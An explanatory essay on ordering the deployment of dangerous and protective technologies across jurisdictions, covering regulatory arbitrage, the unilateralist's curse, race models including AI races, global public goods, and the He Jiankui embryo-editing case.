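# Regulatory arbitrage, unilateral deployment and the ordering of new technologies across borders

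## What it means to order deployment, and how borders get in the way

Deployment ordering means choosing which technologies come into use first once they have been invented. It is part of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. Neither requires stopping a dangerous technology permanently. Borders make ordering difficult because a law that sets the order applies in only one jurisdiction (a territory with its own rules and enforcement, such as a state, a province or a special economic zone), while a new technology can come into use in any of them.

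The same two technologies can have different effects depending on which is deployed first. A powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all conventional encryption, but there is a form of encryption that resists quantum computers. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* treats the race to get this encryption in place as a clear example of ordering deployment. If banks, hospitals and ministries install it before anyone runs such a computer, the computer can read only what they left unprotected. If the computer comes first, everyone who has a secret is exposed.

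### From Bostrom to Sandbrink

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought that in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A fully effective ban would be exceedingly hard to achieve if the technology needed no rare materials or large factories. But he thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. His main example was molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. He wanted defences deployed before many independent powers held offensive versions, because a technology that many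 share is extremely hard to contain.

Bostrom later stated the doubt more strongly. His claim, which Sandberg calls the technology completion conjecture, is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that technology could possibly provide. If that is even roughly true, what people can still choose is mainly the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines. He sees no strong reason why they had to come after long-range sea voyages, and if they had come before, the New World would have escaped massive pandemics.

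The 2002 text referred to retarding the "implementation" of dangerous technologies, but the definition that McAleese (2022) quotes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* refers to retarding their "development". This change moves the intervention back to the laboratory, before B exists. McAleese's paper, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, also distinguishes two ways of getting A before B. Rushing A is risky if A is itself dangerous. His A is superintelligent AI, and hurrying it leaves less time to make it safe. Holding B back leaves A's schedule unchanged but needs a degree of coordination that he thinks may be difficult to achieve.

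Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought the idea into the study of responsible innovation. Their model case is clean energy, which governments promoted to reduce the harm from fossil fuels. The approach requires that someone can anticipate or identify a technology's effects and that someone can change its timing. They find that both are "sometimes viable". Later versions of the paper make more modest claims. The original abstract held that the approach could still help late in a harmful technology's spread. The December 2023 abstract omits this and describes the approach as one lens among several, not a substitute for wider governance. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach.

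*Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, the same group's post announcing the paper, divides protective technologies into safety technologies, which modify the risky technology itself; defensive technologies, which reduce the risk without changing that technology; and substitutes, which deliver similar benefits at less risk. Borders affect each type differently. A safety technology is part of B, so a copy of B built where no law requires the safeguard will lack it. A defensive technology such as quantum-resistant encryption works wherever its owner installs it, no matter who built B. A substitute reduces demand for B, since people with a good replacement at home have less reason to go abroad for the original.

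All of this presumes that an effective A is possible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that defences may avert some risks but are unlikely to be good enough against every weapon of mass destruction. Without an effective A, ordering amounts only to delaying B, which has a different purpose. *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* points out that someone who cares only about order need not mind whether B arrives in 5 years or 50, provided A is equally likely to come first either way. For that person, a rule that slows A and B alike may therefore gain nothing.

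### The gap between invention and use

The invention-deployment gap is the time between the first demonstration that a technology works and its use outside the laboratory. Once somebody has invented B, this gap is when a government can still impose an order of deployment.

Regulators rarely know what to regulate before a technology is invented. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that Soviet officials saw no significant military or economic value in the work and that the censors let him publish it. By his account, American engineers translated the book and used it for the stealth bomber. Once a technology is widely adopted, regulators know far more about it but have far less power to control it. This is the Collingridge dilemma, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends examining its two halves, knowledge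 and control, separately. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe a similar dilemma for general-purpose AI, where acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

For a while in the gap, regulators can both learn what B does from a working demonstration and control it, because B still needs investors, premises, staff and paying customers before it leaves the laboratory. Sandberg finds research and commercialisation more sensitive to bans than technologies themselves, because most researchers work openly in organisations that try to follow the law, and businesses tend to avoid lawsuits and regulatory uncertainty. Bostrom's nanotechnology scenario from 2002 is also set in the gap. One laboratory has just built a general-purpose assembler, most of the underlying research is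 public, and others will soon catch up. Bostrom proposes regulation that limits the uses of assemblers, under thorough monitoring, until countermeasures are in place, but need not ban them.

The gap can also end gradually. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator who lets a technology scale up slowly, which leaves time to learn about its harms and build protections against them.

Some technologies have hardly any gap. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict the export of strong encryption, but the attempt largely failed because algorithms and code are easy to copy. A also has a gap, which only does harm. Permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, date from the 1960s. Sandberg notes that the military resented them and that installation lagged behind the order for many years.

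How much a pause on B achieves therefore depends on how fast A spreads and how fast others reach B. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models whether to release AI systems that anyone can download, gives a formula for the chance that a protection comes into use during such a pause and before an adversary finds a substitute for the withheld system. Suppose A takes three years on average to spread, another country needs one year on average to build its own B, and the strict country holds B back for a year. A then has an 18% chance of arriving first. If the strict country holds B back forever, the chance rises only to 25%. The limit on A is the first-deployment date, the earliest date on which anyone uses B in any jurisdiction.

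### Four ways an order can fail

Suppose a country forbids the use of B until its banks, hospitals and ministries have installed A.

The company that built B may move its engineers to a country that lets it sell, and the strict country then loses both the industry and its say over timing. The prospect of a move can weaken a rule before anyone leaves. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Privately funded work continued, and Sandberg reports that individual states funded the research themselves to keep it from moving overseas.

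B may stay abroad while customers from the strict country travel to use it, as some medical patients do, or rent time on it over a network. A government can sometimes reach these customers through something that remains within its borders. When the United States wanted to curb online gambling in 2006, it stopped banks and card companies from processing the payments. People still evaded the law, but by Sandberg's account it prevented the growth of a gambling market aimed at Americans.

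A local actor may break rules that nobody enforces. A laboratory inside the strict country already owns a B and runs it on other people's messages, counting on there being no inspectors. Sandberg's list of people who acted without state oversight includes He Jiankui, who undertook heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change.

A state may also choose to deploy early. An intelligence service that can read its rivals' messages has a strong reason to use B before the rivals install A. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes a general pattern in which actors rush to deploy because they know a competitor may gain the benefits of going first. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), one country's own pacing rules may even raise global risk by letting the follower catch up. Bostrom's answer to states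 that refuse to join was pressure and, in the extreme case, a pre-emptive strike, which suggests that fully enforcing an order of deployment might require force.

Regulatory arbitrage means moving work, firms or customers to another jurisdiction because its rules or enforcement are weaker. Only the moving developer and the travelling customer are doing this. The laboratory that breaks the law at home is not, because it moves nothing. A treaty that harmonises rules would not help there, since the country already has the right rule but lacks inspectors. The distinction is less clear when a scientist picks a country because its inspectors are lax, but that choice does count as arbitrage.

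A state that deploys early writes its own rules, so it is not escaping them either. This is unilateral deployment, in which one actor or state uses a technology without the agreement of others it affects, and the remedy has to change what governments do. Arbitrage and unilateral deployment can make each other worse. A state that wants B soon may compete for foreign developers by loosening its rules, and companies that take advantage of this are practising arbitrage.

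In all four cases B needs only one willing actor, which exposes the order to the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, so someone acts too often. Sandberg notes that the same logic can also help, since one convinced funder can be enough to get A developed. But A has to be in wide use, and a single funder cannot install it in every bank.

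### Ordinary differences between laws

Two countries may have different laws because their citizens weigh the same risk differently, so the difference is not necessarily a failure. *The worsening divergence of biotechnology* attributes much of the variation in how countries take up biotechnology to national "risk culture". It cites the European Union, where the public and regulators are still reluctant to approve genetically modified crops after decades of research and commercial use. Other countries can plant these crops without obliging Europeans to eat them.

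Differences between countries also help people learn about a technology. When it spreads slowly or unevenly, people can watch what it does and build protections, as they did with cars. If every country adopted or refused B on the same day, nobody would have a comparison. Differences also limit the damage from bad judgement, which is common with new technology. Hiram Maxim, asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, answered that it would make war impossible. Strict countries can be wrong too, and the results in a permissive country can then provide evidence against their rules.

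That benefit depends on countries looking at each other's results. *The worsening divergence of biotechnology* warns that once a society has judged an innovation too risky, that perception is hard to reverse, even when evidence of safety or efficacy emerges. For general-purpose AI, the differences between countries are only starting to become law. Bengio and colleagues found early in 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary and that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices compulsory.

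The case for letting countries set different rules is strong when a technology's effects fall only on people who accepted them. Code-breaking does not meet this condition, because its victims can live anywhere. Travelling abroad for a treatment that endangers only the patient comes close to meeting it, even though such travel is regulatory arbitrage by definition. Arbitrage is therefore not always harmful, but it defeats an ordering when the permissive country's choice puts people elsewhere at risk before their protection is ready.

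### What different kinds of evidence can show

How many violations a planned order of deployment can tolerate depends on the technology being held back. Bostrom thought that imperfect enforcement might be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that a single breach could be terminal with nanobots that replicate themselves in the wild. Which evidence matters also depends on whether a single breach could be terminal.

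For technologies like nanobots, the question is whether anyone, anywhere, will deploy first, and case reports are the most direct evidence on this. A well-documented case records when the technology was first deployed, who deployed it and which rule that person avoided. One such case proves that a deployment order can be broken. Cases can't be used to estimate how often people evade a rule, because those it deterred seldom leave a record. Researchers can use formal models to calculate how few permissive jurisdictions are enough to break the order, given the models' assumptions.

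In cases like ozone depletion, the harm depends on the total amount of activity that moves, which statistical studies of where firms and researchers locate can estimate. Because their estimates are averages, these studies are a poor guide to what a single unusual firm or researcher will do.

Past competition between states can show whether governments deployed a technology sooner because a rival might. But there are few cases, and the motives are mixed, since a government that deployed early may simply have wanted the benefits. With international agreements, it can be clear that restraint held but not why. Most countries condemned and banned human reproductive cloning, but Sandberg attributes the bans' success to very low demand. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons preceded any battlefield use, but interest in those weapons also appears low. Nuclear weapons are a harder test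 of restraint, and so a better guide to a B that people badly want. Sandberg attributes restraint there to the difficulty of the engineering, which made it possible to restrict materials and key components, and to political pressure more than legal restrictions.

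## Theory: when one permissive jurisdiction is enough

### The decision to move

An actor that wants to use B, the dangerous technology, can wait for permission at home or go where the wait is shorter. It gains by moving when

value of the delay avoided > cost of moving + expected penalty

The delay avoided is the wait at home minus the wait abroad. The expected penalty is the chance that a regulator or court punishes the move, multiplied by the size of the punishment.

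In a hypothetical example, a company expects to earn £2 million for every month earlier that it sells B. The regulator at home will take 36 months and a regulator abroad will take 6, so moving saves 30 months, worth £60 million. New premises and staff cost £25 million, and the company sees a 10% chance of a £100 million fine, which adds an expected cost of £10 million. It moves because the £60 million gain exceeds the £35 million total cost. It would stay if the home regulator were less than 17.5 months slower, or if the chance of the fine rose above 35%.

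The home government can therefore keep the company by shortening its own delay, but this leaves less time for A, the protective technology, to spread. Raising the penalty preserves that time, but it usually takes extraterritorial law, which applies a state's rules to conduct outside its territory. For a patient who wants a treatment, moving may cost only a plane ticket and a hotel, so a much shorter delay is enough to make the trip worthwhile.

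The inequality treats the rules abroad as fixed, but a host country may change them to attract the company, and it can both shorten the delay there and subsidise the move. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so national regulation could set off competition between regulators instead of making development more responsible. But they also cite earlier research in which regulatory competition sometimes raised the level of regulation, so competition will not necessarily weaken the rules.

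The value of a month also depends on how close rivals are. A scientist who wants to be first may be happy to wait three years if nobody else is close, but unwilling to wait three weeks if somebody is.

### The first-deployment date

The first-deployment date, which A has to beat, depends on when each jurisdiction invents B and how long it then delays its use:

first-deployment date = minimum, over all jurisdictions, of (invention date + local delay)

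Suppose that country X invents B in 2030 and delays its use by ten years, Y invents it in 2032 and delays by six, and Z invents it in 2034 and delays by one. They would deploy it in 2040, 2038 and 2035, so the first-deployment date is 2035. X could double its delay without changing that date. If Z added five years to its delay, first deployment would come only three years later, in 2038, because Y would then deploy first.

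Now suppose X's inventors move to Z in 2031. Z no longer has to wait until 2034 for its own scientists and can deploy in 2032. If X had delayed B by only three years, the inventors might have stayed, and the first use would have come in 2033. In that case, the ten-year rule has brought deployment forward by a year. The more easily inventors can move, the closer the first-deployment date comes to the earliest invention date anywhere plus the shortest delay anywhere.

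If a single use of B harms everyone, the ordering works only if A is in place before this minimum, 2032, however careful X and Y are. If B harms only its users, the ordering's success depends on the share of people exposed. For example, if Z has 2% of the world's population and 1% of everybody else travels there to use B, about 3% of people are exposed, and the rules in X and Y still protect the other 97%.

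The formula is cruder than it looks, because B may at first be used only on a limited scale. A prototype in Z may harm nobody for years. But scientists in other countries learn from a successful prototype that B is possible, which can help them invent it sooner even if Z keeps the details secret.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every government cared only about the common good, one of them would probably permit B by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of twenty countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everyone.

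Their model starts with an initiative that has the same true value whoever undertakes it. Suppose that value is negative, so nobody should act. Each actor estimates it with some random error, independent of everyone else's, and acts if the estimate comes out positive. Let p be the chance that one actor makes this mistake. The chance that this actor holds back is 1 − p, and the chance that all n actors hold back is (1 − p)^n. So the chance that at least one of them acts is

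1 − (1 − p)^n

If each actor independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 41% with five actors and 88% with twenty. To reduce that chance to 10% with twenty actors, each would have to be wrong only about 0.5% of the time.

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The average of many estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which rises as the group grows. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item wins it and overpays.

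The size of p depends on how bad the initiative is. When errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each actor has about a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and with four actors, the chance that at least one acts is roughly half. An obviously terrible B tempts few governments, so the curse matters most for a B whose harm is real but easy to underestimate. Rabbits in Australia are an example. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two from England in 1859 and reportedly said that a few could do little harm.

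Bostrom and his co-authors point out that the curse also works in reverse. If every signatory has to ratify a treaty before it takes effect, the most pessimistic signatory decides, so good treaties fail too often. Both problems can undermine an attempt to hold back B, since one sceptic can block a treaty forbidding B and leave one optimist free to deploy it.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that regulators' errors are independent. If twenty regulators all rely on the same safety trial, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that someone acts stays much closer to 10% than to 88%. Real regulators' errors are presumably partly correlated. The n in the formula counts only actors able to use B, so the curse is weaker for a technology that few countries can build.

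### The principle of conformity and its critics

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone who could act alone for the common good should do so less often, by enough to remove the excess unilateral action that the unilateralist's curse produces. Actors can start by sharing evidence, though they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the evidence is dangerous to share.

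An actor can also discount its own estimate without talking to anyone. It asks what the initiative would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group, since its decision only matters in that case. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1, the size of the typical error, with four.

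The remaining method is for each actor to follow the group's decision even if it still disagrees. The actors could hold a majority vote, or each could act only if it expects that a majority would approve. Nobody would accept a rule that let the tallest person decide, but even that arbitrary rule would remove the bias towards action.

Deferring to the law is the most familiar version, but it fails when laws differ between countries. If every scientist obeys national law, governments make the choice instead, and the government that thinks best of B is the most likely to allow it. A scientist can then move there and go ahead with B while obeying a rule that was supposed to prevent unilateral action. A vote among countries would avoid this, but Bostrom and his co-authors leave open whether a country should have a vote if it intends to go ahead regardless of the result.

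The principle also applies only to actors who want the common good. The company for which moving is worth £60 million is not mistaken about its own interests, so asking it to distrust its judgement would achieve little. The arithmetic still applies if p is the chance that a company finds the move profitable, but the remedy has to change what the company gains or pays.

Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions already control much of the problem. He thinks it very unlikely that one city would start a geoengineering project over the objections of the rest of the world, because international negotiation would get in the way. Similarly, he thinks a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, since later testing exists to catch the dangers. But he makes exceptions for rare extreme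 harms, areas with weak regulation and new technologies. A planned order of deployment is usually concerned with exactly these exceptions, so his response does little to weaken the case for worrying about B, though it does show why nobody should apply the curse to every new product.

A more direct objection is that people who acted alone have mostly done good. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be a false alarm. It argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, including punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of finding better methods, and that a general rule of conforming would slow progress further. Where caution is needed, as with weapons, the harms are widely understood and altruists acting alone are a minor factor.

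Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, who proposed the principle, raised this problem themselves in a 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*. They admitted that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this "embarrassing for our argumentation". They offered several replies. People may remember the successes of independent thinkers better than their failures. Past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. Or humanity may have been lucky. If these thinkers were all in effect betting that science would be beneficial, their successes came from a single bet, and counting them separately exaggerates the evidence.

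These replies lead to different advice. If the past was lucky, people should adopt the principle now. If people were too deferential and still are, removing only the curse could make things worse. The objection is strongest for a medical treatment that endangers only its users, since strict countries can then learn from a permissive one. It is much weaker for a B that can do irreversible harm everywhere. Tubman and Semmelweis did not risk harm of that kind, so a good record in cases like theirs is poor evidence about larger risks.

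The draft also raised a concern, largely dropped from the published paper, that better coordination helps whoever is coordinating, including a criminal cartel. The few countries able to build B might agree among themselves to use it, while the billions of people it affects would have no vote.

### What kind of cooperation an ordering needs

The economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by how many countries have to contribute to them. Such goods benefit people in every country, and one country can enjoy them without leaving less for others. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, describes these goods as a spectrum.

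One capable country can supply a single-best-effort good for everyone, such as a system for deflecting an asteroid. A weakest-link good fails unless every country contributes. Polio eradication is the standard example, because the virus can spread again from any country that still has it. Aggregate-effort goods lie between these and depend on the total contribution of all countries. Slowing climate change is one such good, and Monaco's emissions hardly affect it. The book also has a chapter on mutual restraint, which the Holy Cross Library catalogue describes as "agreeing what states ought not to do".

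Deployment ordering needs several of these at once:

| Task | Type of problem | What one unwilling country can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing A | Single best effort | Little, if another country pays for it |
| Installing A wherever people are at risk | Aggregate effort | Leave its own people unprotected |
| Holding back a B whose harm accumulates | Mutual restraint, aggregate effort | Add its own share of the harm |
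| Holding back a B that harms everyone at first use | Mutual restraint, weakest link | Defeat the ordering |

The last row is the case where one permissive jurisdiction is enough. As with polio, the least careful country determines the result, but the remedy may differ. A country that still has polio normally wants to eliminate it and may lack only money or a working health service, which richer countries can provide. A country that permits B may do so because it profits, in which case other countries have to compensate it for the profit it would give up or penalize it.

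Mutual restraint is also harder than agreeing on a standard, because a country that abandons restraint on B may get rich. *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Carnegie Council's summary of a talk by Barrett, includes the example of coordinating international time. That coordination is difficult to arrange but easy to maintain, because a country that set its clocks by its own system would mainly inconvenience itself.

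One country's effort can be enough to invent A, so this looks easy by comparison. But Anomaly notes that even goods of this kind tend to be undersupplied, because each capable government would like another to pay. A country gains nothing by delaying B while it waits for someone else to fund A. Once A exists, it can make restraint cheaper. Anomaly points out that ozone-damaging chemicals had fairly inexpensive and effective substitutes, while fossil fuels at the time did not.

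A ban is a global public good only if it benefits people in other countries. Barrett counts international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as such goods, but Anomaly thinks this stretches the idea too far. Many people have no informed opinion on these techniques, and predictions that they will prove dangerous may become obsolete. It is also not enough that people are upset to learn of something done abroad. Anomaly argues that if their knowledge were the harm, covering up a massacre would be a public good, and might cost less than preventing it.

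His criticism matters for heritable genome editing, where most of the physical risk falls on the child and the child's descendants. A state may have good moral reasons to forbid it, but a birth in a permissive country does not endanger everyone else the way a first use of the code-breaking computer might. Treating both as weakest-link problems would exaggerate how much one permissive clinic can undo.

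### Races

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which every competitor would gain from being first, unlike in the unilateralist's curse. They had AI in mind but say the model also fits other technologies that give the winner a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

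Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and those wins have become riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. A larger µ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

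Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When two teams with full enmity and µ = 2 know nothing about capabilities, they choose full safety. If each knows its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%. If each also knows its rival's, the chance rises to 42%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This makes agreements harder to design, since inspections that build trust also reveal who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also make agreements harder to reach.

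The model does not include national safety rules, but they are easy to add. Suppose a strict country requires full safety from a team with a capability of 0.9, which gives the team a score of −0.1. A team in a permissive country has a capability of only 0.5 but chooses a safety level of 0.4, so it scores 0.1. Because of the strict rule, the less capable and less careful team wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

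#### Why a larger disaster may not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that fear of a disaster, even a very bad one, may not make everyone wait. The model has two states. The state that deploys first bears a cost I and, with probability π, wins a prize V, of which the other state gets a share S. With probability 1 − π, a catastrophe occurs and each state loses D.

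The follower suffers D as well, so a state comparing the two positions finds the same expected loss on both sides, and it cancels out. Leading becomes better than following once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

and D appears nowhere in this. D does affect whether deployment is worth its risks at all. For that, V has to exceed (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π).

With invented numbers, let I = 10, π = 0.5, D = 200 and S = 0. A state prefers leading to following when the prize exceeds 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 220. Tan calls the range between 20 and 220 the "suicide region". At a prize of 100, the leader expects to lose 60 and the follower expects to lose 100, so both rush to lead. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 420, while the lower limit stays at 20.

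The result depends on the harm being shared. If the catastrophe struck only the state that deployed, D would no longer cancel, and leading would beat following only above 220. A state therefore has a reason of its own to wait when the harm from a B stays within its borders, but not when the harm is global. The global case is the hard one in both this model and the first-deployment formula.

The result also depends on whether a state expects its rival to hold back if it waits. Tan compares leading with following a rival who deploys, but if both states waited, each would get 0, which is better than the leader's −60. If a state believes that its rival would also wait, a larger disaster is a reason to wait, as intuition suggests. Tan contrasts his model with 2025 work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable once the risk outweighs the advantage of going first. He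 attributes the difference to timing, because they study states that have yet to decide whether to race, while he studies a race already under way.

A state that believes it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to deploy, and that reason grows with D. If it gives itself a 60% chance of success and its rival 50%, the 10-point difference makes leading worth 20 more to it when D = 200. Both states may believe they are the safer one, so both may have this extra reason to deploy.

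Tan proposes making the leader liable for the harm or sharing the prize. In the example above, the suicide region would disappear only if the follower received about 48% of the prize. Liability works for companies under a common legal system, but somebody outside would have to make a state pay, and a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to collect damages.

#### Making cooperation rational

Askell and colleagues accept that competition can push companies to cut safety, and they cite the race model, but they argue that the payoffs are not fixed. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, large shared gains if everyone cooperates, small losses from cooperating alone, small gains from defecting alone, and large shared losses if everyone defects. Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else.

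In a small example of these conditions, again with invented payoffs, two countries each get 10 if both hold back B and 0 if both deploy it. A country that deploys alone gets 6, and one that holds back alone gets −5. Holding back is then the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to do the same. If A is already partly in place, so that holding back alone costs only 2, that threshold falls to 33%. Early protection can therefore make it easier to agree on delaying B. But if deploying alone were worth 12, more than the 10 each country gets when both hold back, a country would do better to deploy however much it trusted its rival.

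The same bargain is harder with more countries. If deployment by any one of nineteen others would spoil it, a country needs to be about 97% confident that each will hold back to be 56% confident that all will, assuming their decisions are independent. A separate calculation is needed to estimate how many defections an agreement could survive if strong AI sped up invention.

Askell and her co-authors also question whether being first is such an advantage. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes and wait for clearer regulation, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh the leader's. The race may also have no fixed end, in which case the same companies compete repeatedly and can reward or punish each other. Askell and her co-authors present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Other industries give some reason for hope. Drug companies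 also want to sell early, but regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum standard their products must meet. Those pressures are weaker across borders, and Askell and her co-authors concede that very fast progress would make a race more like a single encounter, with less reason to cooperate.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 role-playing games held between 2020 and 2024, in which players ran governments and AI companies. Players found it hard to cooperate and usually did so only when a government imposed it. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down, and the losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying. These findings are three facilitators' reflections on a game built around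 a race, so they reflect what players found plausible more than what states would do. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, which counts against Tan's assumption that the follower gets almost nothing.

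## Embryo editing and mitochondrial replacement: the case reports

Reproductive medicine has two well-documented cases in which someone used a new technology before most governments would allow it. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos. The other case, the only one that involved crossing a border, came two years earlier, when the New York fertility doctor John Zhang announced a birth after mitochondrial replacement. This procedure combines the parents' DNA with a donor's mitochondria, which supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own.

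The physical risk of mitochondrial replacement, like that of embryo editing, falls mainly on the child and any descendants. The two cases can show how a determined person gets around a rule and how far ahead of the cautious countries this puts him.

### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui, then an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and edited their embryos with CRISPR-Cas9. This tool cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen place, and the cell then repairs the cut. He targeted CCR5, the gene for a receptor that HIV uses to infect white blood cells. Some Europeans inherit a shortened version of the gene, known as Δ32, that slows or resists infection.

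A cell that repairs a cut by itself often loses or gains a few letters of DNA. Wang and Yang (2019), in *Gene-edited babies*, reviewed the data He presented and found that no experiment was designed to produce Δ32 and that the edits were random changes of this kind. One twin, known as Lulu, had one normal copy of CCR5 and one missing 15 letters. Her sister Nana had two altered copies. Nobody had studied what these new variants do in people. Of 19 edited embryos He's team tested, 12 still contained unedited copies of the gene, and the test could not show whether other cells in the same embryo carried different changes.

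The medical benefit was close to zero. Wang and Yang, who work on gene editing in China, point out that established fertility treatment already allows a man with HIV to father healthy children.

The Guangdong authorities published their findings in January 2019. According to the passage quoted in *Making sense of it all*, in June 2016 He Jiankui set up a secret team that included foreigners, and from March 2017 he used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team sent healthy people to take the blood tests in their place. The South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case* reports that the court later found that doctors had implanted the embryos without knowing they had been edited. Two women became pregnant and had three children between them.

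The doctors may not have known what He was doing, but a public relations specialist he had hired listed some sixty people outside the project who knew or suspected, according to *The Untold Story of the ‘Circle of Trust’* (Cohen, 2019). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) named three Stanford scientists who had extensive contact with him: William Hurlbut, Matthew Porteus and Stephen Quake, his former fellowship adviser. Some confidants doubted he would go through with it. Others raised concerns, which he ignored. China's health commission, its Academy of Sciences and He's own university all said they had known nothing.

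One remedy for the unilateralist's curse is for actors to share their evidence and opinions before anyone acts, and this case is discouraging for it. He shared his plans fairly widely and heard objections, but only from people who had no power to stop him. The people with that power apparently did not hear about them.

### Relocation, weak enforcement or unilateral action?

China had banned what He Jiankui did, so the case does not prove that a scientist shut out of strict countries will find a lax one. He had worked at Stanford before doing the experiment in China, but China was his own country and he already had a job there.

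The ban dated from 2003, when the Ministry of Health issued guidelines for fertility clinics. According to Liu (2020), in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, the guidelines prohibited manipulating the genome of human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction. John Zhang's work had helped prompt them. That year he and colleagues reported a pregnancy in China from an early form of mitochondrial replacement. None of the three fetuses survived to birth. The ministry responded to the report by forbidding the technique as a treatment for infertility. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* (Johnson and Bowman, 2022), a legal study of how governments apply old rules to new reproductive technologies, describes both cases.

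The guidelines carried no criminal penalties, and the regulator's main sanction was to revoke a clinic's licence, which would not have affected a university scientist who ran no clinic. Enforcement was also patchy. Johnson and Bowman describe responsibilities scattered among national and local bodies with little coordination, and inspections that had fallen behind the industry's growth.

The forgeries are the best evidence against the relocation reading. Someone who picks a jurisdiction because it permits his work does not need a fake ethics certificate or stand-ins for blood tests. He behaved like someone evading a rule that he expected officials to enforce if they noticed. He had no reason to go elsewhere. Staying avoided the burden of moving, and his expected penalty was low because detection was unlikely and the guidelines threatened little.

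So this is a case of weak enforcement at home, and an official who checked the ethics certificate might have prevented the births. It is also a case of unilateral deployment, since one person used the technology without the agreement of his government, most of his profession or the children, who could not have given it. The Chinese state did not choose to go first, and nothing in the record suggests that it wanted to get ahead of a rival.

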